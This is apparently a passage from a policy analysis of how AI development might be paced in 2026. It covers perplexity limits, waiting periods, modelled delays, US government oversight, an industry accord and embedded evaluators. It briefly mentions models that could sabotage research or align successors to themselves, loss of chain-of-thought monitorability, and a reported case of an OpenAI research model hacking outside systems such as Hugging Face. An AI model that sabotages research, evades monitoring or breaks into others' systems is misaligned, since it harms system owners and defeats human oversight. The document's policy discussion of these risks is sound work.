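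A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over the draft treaty's limit on training operations, which gets weaker as methods improve. The perplexity limit captures gains from better pretraining methods as well as from more chips. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers it "directionally much better than just compute".

Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes it hard to compare companies. This may also distort OpenAI's own curve, since the company changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on little data.

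Each company could instead track its own models on its own scale. Anthropic has published its loss curve, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare the slopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves, but not the numbers on them. A common limit would still require someone to decide which number at Anthropic corresponds to 0.70 at OpenAI.

Anthropic's figures include more cases where perplexity doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 compared with 149). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. A low loss also doesn't show what an agent will do with access to other people's systems, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*.

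In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that developers can change the number through how they organise training or format the test. A company approaching a limit would want its model's loss to look worse. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69 on ordinary code and 1.20 on very unusual code. If the company made a fifth of the test very unusual code, the reported loss would be 0.79, and the model would seem well short of a limit of 0.70. An outside body could reduce the problem by testing every company's models on a secret collection of code.

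Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only an eighth if it is 0.30. KIberblick lists this uncertainty among the weaknesses Pachocki concedes, and explains that near the minimum, small improvements in loss could mean large jumps in ability.

A limit on loss might still help developers keep monitoring models through their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower loss can do more work without writing out any reasoning. Kaplan's warning about a shift to reinforcement learning could also be right, so a limit on loss would need a second limit, on what happens after pretraining. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring,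 and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period temporarily keeps a new model out of AI research. Amodei would start with 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models and let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies should wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would slow progress and also delay when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

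Officials would have to know when a model finished training, whether it was significantly more capable, and what the staff used it for. The date is the easiest to check. A company could file a digital fingerprint of the weights on the day training ended, and any further training would change the fingerprint and restart the delay.

The word "significantly" leaves the largest loophole. A company that releases small updates every few weeks could argue that none of them is a significant step, even if ten of them together would be. It could also use the new model to write training data for an older one whose waiting period had ended. And staff might use the new model for "product work" that also helped research. Embedded evaluators could check for this in the company's records of which models did which tasks, but only if those records were complete.

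Economic theory gives some support to limits on speed. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who doesn't know how people will learn about a new technology, which may happen through scaling it up or as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted along the way, gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is the only rule with that guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator would not later want to abandon it.

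A waiting period only approximates a cap on how fast capability may increase, because it controls when a company may use a model but not how much better that model may be. An actual cap would require an agreed measure of capability, which nobody has yet.

### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long Anthropic's voluntary steps and Amodei's proposed rule would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives the median delays.

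| Limit | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

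The last two rows assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. If companies could avoid the wait by making small updates, the delay would be shorter. The 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the rapid advance towards the two milestones, but Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. The six-week figure assumes that other research continues.

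Each estimate for the waiting periods is the middle of a wide range of simulated outcomes, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The difference between two weeks and two months is therefore more informative than either number.

The results also depend on how much AI contributes to AI research. If Erdil is right that the supply of chips will hold progress back, keeping a new model out of research for a waiting period will cause less delay. But capabilities would also be less likely to run out of control in that case, so the waiting period would cause the most delay when that danger is greatest.

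Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, but his proposed wait would add at most about five months before the second milestone. A longer wait might come closer. In the table, a 90-day wait delays that milestone by about 1.7 times the length of the wait. At the same ratio, the nine-month wait suggested in August would delay it by about 15 months. The true figure may be lower, because the ratio is smaller for a 90-day wait than for a 14-day one, and because a rule can't delay a milestone that arrives before companies have built many models under it.

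### Why repeated waits add up

If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a single wait of *d* days delays the next model by only *d*/3 days, as in the invented example of models A and B. But there is another wait when the next model arrives.

If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and the problems get harder at the same rate, every generation takes equally long without a wait. Under these assumptions, a wait at every generation adds the same delay each time. The table compares this with a single training run that starts six weeks late while research continues.

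| Generations built since the limit began | 14-day wait each time | 60-day wait each time | One run six weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 20 days | 14 days |
| 3 | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days |
| 6 | 28 days | 120 days | 14 days |

The total delay equals one wait after three generations and two waits after six. The AI Futures Project's medians have roughly the same proportions. The match is partly luck, since the figure of 1.5 is invented, but repeated waits probably add up in the project's model for a similar reason.

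The late training run delays research only once. After the company has the new model, nothing further slows the next generation, so the total delay stays at 14 days. If the company delayed every run by six weeks, those delays would add up too.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days is even lower than 14 days. One possible reason is that the new model speeds up research by much less than 50%. If it made researchers 1.07 times as fast, doing without it for six weeks would set them back by less than three days. The delay also frees chips for experiments, and the run can include six more weeks of discoveries, so the late model may be better than the one originally planned.

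### What Anthropic's six weeks are for

Postponing dangerous AI by two or three days would achieve little. But Amodei wrote that the purpose of Anthropic's training delay was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic can do that work during the six weeks even if the rest of the field reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

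Some safety work is more useful before a training run than after it. Pretraining produces weights worth stealing, so it makes sense for Anthropic to repair its systems first. Changing a training method before the run also wastes less computing time than changing it months later. The delay should be judged by whether Anthropic fixes problems that would otherwise have affected its next model. The security problems it says it has already repaired are some evidence of this, but their number doesn't show how serious they were. Anthropic could give better evidence by letting its embedded evaluators report what changed between the original start date and the new one.

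Lifland considers the modelled delay from the 14-day wait "non-negligible" if the wait continues, and also values the wait as practice. Anthropic will have to decide which tasks count as capabilities research, stop its staff from using the new model for them, and see how much slower they work without it. If Anthropic publishes the results, legislators could base a longer wait on a measured slowdown instead of a forecast.

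## Who should set the pace

Anthropic chose its own 14-day wait and can drop it at any time. A wait that was binding on every company would need someone to enforce it. In 2026 the US government showed that it could keep a finished model off the market, but it did not try to limit how fast companies trained new ones.

### What Washington did in 2026

In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described this as a sharp change for an administration that had wanted to beat China by innovating without guardrails. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable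 federal rules, hoped the government would go further. The group's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) praised a reported plan to screen models before release, and argued that Claude Mythos had made voluntary, developer-led oversight inadequate.

In June President Trump signed an executive order that kept oversight voluntary. A group led by the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, was to write a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Clark (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* that the order required no licence or approval, but some industry leaders feared that stricter controls would follow.

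On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used existing export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Export controls are meant to keep technology from reaching foreigners, but a company that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to shut out everybody. Both models were offline until 1 July. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in stages, because officials thought it was about as capable as Anthropic's two models.

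Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for officials to have the legal power to block deployments when independent assessments found unacceptable risks, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States could now stop a model from spreading, but had not settled who should decide, what evidence should be enough, or how the public would know the decision was justified.

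### Why critics call it licensing

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed the largest companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed sources in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a source said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

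On paper, a company could refuse almost everything the government asked for in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Testing agreements with five companies | Yes |
| June | Order to write a framework for reviews before release | Yes |
| 12 June to 1 July | Export controls on two Anthropic models | No |
| 4 August | White House briefs companies on the framework | Yes |
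| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord | Yes |

Critics speak of licensing because the one compulsory step makes the voluntary ones harder to refuse. A company that declines a review knows that officials can take its model off the market afterwards. A suspension can be worse for the company than a review, even though the one in June lasted 19 days and a review can last 30. The company can't know in advance how long a suspension will last, and cutting off customers who already rely on a model is worse than making them wait for it.

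Under a published licensing system, applicants would at least know what they had to prove. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's approach. ARI, which wants more regulation than Thierer does, also objected to the secrecy, saying that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms.

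Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew exactly which hacking tests triggered a review could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed account of a dangerous capability might help attackers. But officials could publish the deadlines, the general criteria and the appeals process without revealing those details. For this reason, Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency.

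The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. Review before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall published weights.

The framework could slow research in one way. Nolan quotes an earlier report that employees would have limited access to a model during its review. If this applied to a company's own researchers, and the model made research 1.5 times as fast, 30 days without it would delay its successor by ten days. But companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and by then their researchers may have been using them for months.

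### An accord that is "morally binding"

On 3 September, five state legislators who had led the writing of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California directly asked every frontier laboratory to join a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would check their compliance. It would last until safety research had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities.

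Legislators rarely ask companies to regulate themselves. Bores and colleagues expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, though they did not see the framework as a substitute for laws. They also said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but did not explain how competitors could agree on a pace without breaking competition law.

The companies signed a different agreement on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

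1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

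The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord meets part of the legislators' request, since it provides for outside checks and regular meetings, but it doesn't limit the pace of development or create legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

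Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, it shows the weakness of the first two layers, because an internal team can find a problem and still fail to persuade its bosses. The board committee could overrule those executives, but directors also have to consider the company's commercial success.

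### Conscience and commercial interest

Dave Karpf's criticism of Amodei would apply to almost any head of an AI company. Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that commercial pressure warps good intentions in predictable ways. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He also thinks Amodei asks only for rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as a requirement that every company adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already has.

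Anthropic's record partly supports Karpf, since in February the company dropped its promise to pause dangerous development. But Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In June, three months before Karpf wrote, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in November he extended the request to training.

Companies sometimes give up money for safety, but the public can't rely on them to keep doing so when investors lose patience or a rival catches up. While Anthropic was preparing its stock market flotation, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will expect a return too.

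The companies know much more about their models than any official does, which gives them one advantage in judging how fast to release them. Embedded evaluators are meant to give outsiders some of that knowledge.

### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

Amodei's September proposal would give evaluators access much like an employee's. They would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models. They would also examine training methods, which matters because a test of the finished model may not reveal that an earlier stage of training rewarded cheating. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

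An evaluator inside the company could see things that an outsider who received only the finished model would miss, such as researchers using a model during its waiting period or a team skipping a required test. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, recommends assessing the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, finds the comparison familiar. It is accurate about the evaluators' access but not about their power.

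| | Supervisors in a bank | Evaluators admitted voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The government requires it | The company invited them |
| If the bank or company ignores them | The government can impose heavy penalties | They can object, and publish what their agreement allows |
| If the bank or company wants them gone | It can't simply send them away | It can end the arrangement |

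Evaluators invited by a company can't make it stop a training run, fix a fault or hand over a document. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed both their value and their limits, since METR could publish its conclusion but not the redacted evidence behind it.

Karpf expects evaluators to lose their independence as well. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would sit beside much richer colleagues and would eventually apply to join them. If evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, Karpf thinks the money would have to come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, that it is not meaningfully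 independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

These are good reasons to change how evaluators are hired and paid, but they don't make evaluators useless. A public body could charge every frontier company a fee and use the money to pay evaluators well. It could also rotate evaluators between companies and make them wait before taking a job at one they had assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise calls for many more auditors and credible oversight of them.

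Evaluators would be more like bank supervisors if they had legal force behind them, and Amodei's November plan would provide it by requiring every frontier company to admit them. Still, a bank supervisor can compare a bank's reserves with a required minimum, while nobody has an equivalent figure for how safe a model is. Evaluators could reliably report that a company had broken a rule about waiting or testing, but they would often have to use their own judgement about whether its next model was too dangerous to train.

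### A power to stop training

In November, Amodei proposed giving officials the power to block training. Parekh calls this power "close to a license to train", because officials could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger.

An agency with that power could slow research. The June export controls hardly did, because Anthropic had already trained both models when Lutnick sent his letter.

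It would also have much more power to do harm. Officials could block a company because they disliked its politics, or approve a favoured company's model on weak evidence. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, so Anthropic has particular reason to worry. The defined process that Amodei wants could guard against such abuses if officials had to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline and give the company reasons it could challenge before an independent judge. Officials could hear sensitive evidence in private and publish a summary telling the public which danger they had found and which rule they had applied.

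Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Lifland, however, called the plan a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, and the charge deserves an answer because safety rules often favour large companies. If tests, paperwork and embedded evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 25%. Anthropic has also passed capability levels that its smaller rivals haven't reached, so a new threshold could stop them from doing the same.

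Whether the plan would have this effect depends on details that Amodei hasn't settled. A 90-day wait that applied only to models significantly more capable than any already in use would mainly delay the leaders, including Anthropic, and would help others catch up. The same wait for every new model would delay every developer. Legislators could also exempt companies far from the frontier and charge for evaluations in proportion to revenue. Amodei mentioned accusations of regulatory capture in his September essay, but nobody can judge whether they are justified until there is a draft law.

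The arrangement that Sacks prefers is also open to capture, because keeping rules voluntary and private doesn't stop leading companies from shaping them to suit themselves. The administration explained its unpublished framework to a handful of large companies, and the government will have a list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful models. Smaller laboratories told Nolan that they feared customers would choose closed models that had the government's approval. Six of the industry's most powerful companies signed the accord and will meet to write its standards.

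Karpf and Sacks both suspect Anthropic of seeking an advantage, but they want nearly opposite remedies. Karpf wants the government to make the rules without letting the industry shape them, while Sacks would rely on the companies and on liability for harm.

### Congress, the states and the courts

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but any bill needs either the signature of a president who wants companies to police themselves or enough votes to override a veto. The federal government therefore seems unlikely to gain the power to stop training soon.

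States can act without waiting for Congress. Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have continued to pass them. In a comment quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the policy analyst Dean Ball accepts that a city can license robotaxis, but argues that building frontier models is clearly interstate commerce and that a federal law should override state rules on it.

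Ball has a good case on pace. A model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, and a company could move its training to avoid a strict state. If several large states required waiting periods that ran at the same time, any company doing business in all of them would in effect have to wait out the longest, and voters elsewhere would have no say. But overriding state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement would leave only voluntary promises. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to do that.

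Courts can act under existing law, though usually only after somebody has been harmed. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for what their products do. Companies could also be liable for some internal models. Hugging Face was not a customer for the research model that broke into its systems, but it knows that OpenAI built the model and could try to show that the company had been careless.

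Judges would be better placed to review officials' decisions about the pace, by hearing appeals from blocked companies, than to set the pace themselves. A judge who awards damages for one break-in doesn't decide how long the industry should wait before training its next model. Companies would stay liable under Amodei's plan, so an official's approval would not protect a company that had ignored a danger it knew about.

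### Decisions that cross borders

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic concerned foreign users, who had no say in it. A decision in Washington could cut off hospitals and companies in allied countries from a model overnight, whether or not their own governments considered the model dangerous. A U.S. limit on training would also affect people abroad without giving them a say, and they too would bear the risks if the limit were set too high.

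No international body can stop a training run, and the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have shown little interest in creating one. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down calls for cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, China's leader.

The US government can do a great deal alone, because most of the leading companies are American. It could enforce waiting periods, put evaluators inside laboratories and stop a training run that looked dangerous. But the many years of slower progress that Lifland wants would outlast the American lead over China, and would probably need an international authority like the one in the draft treaty.
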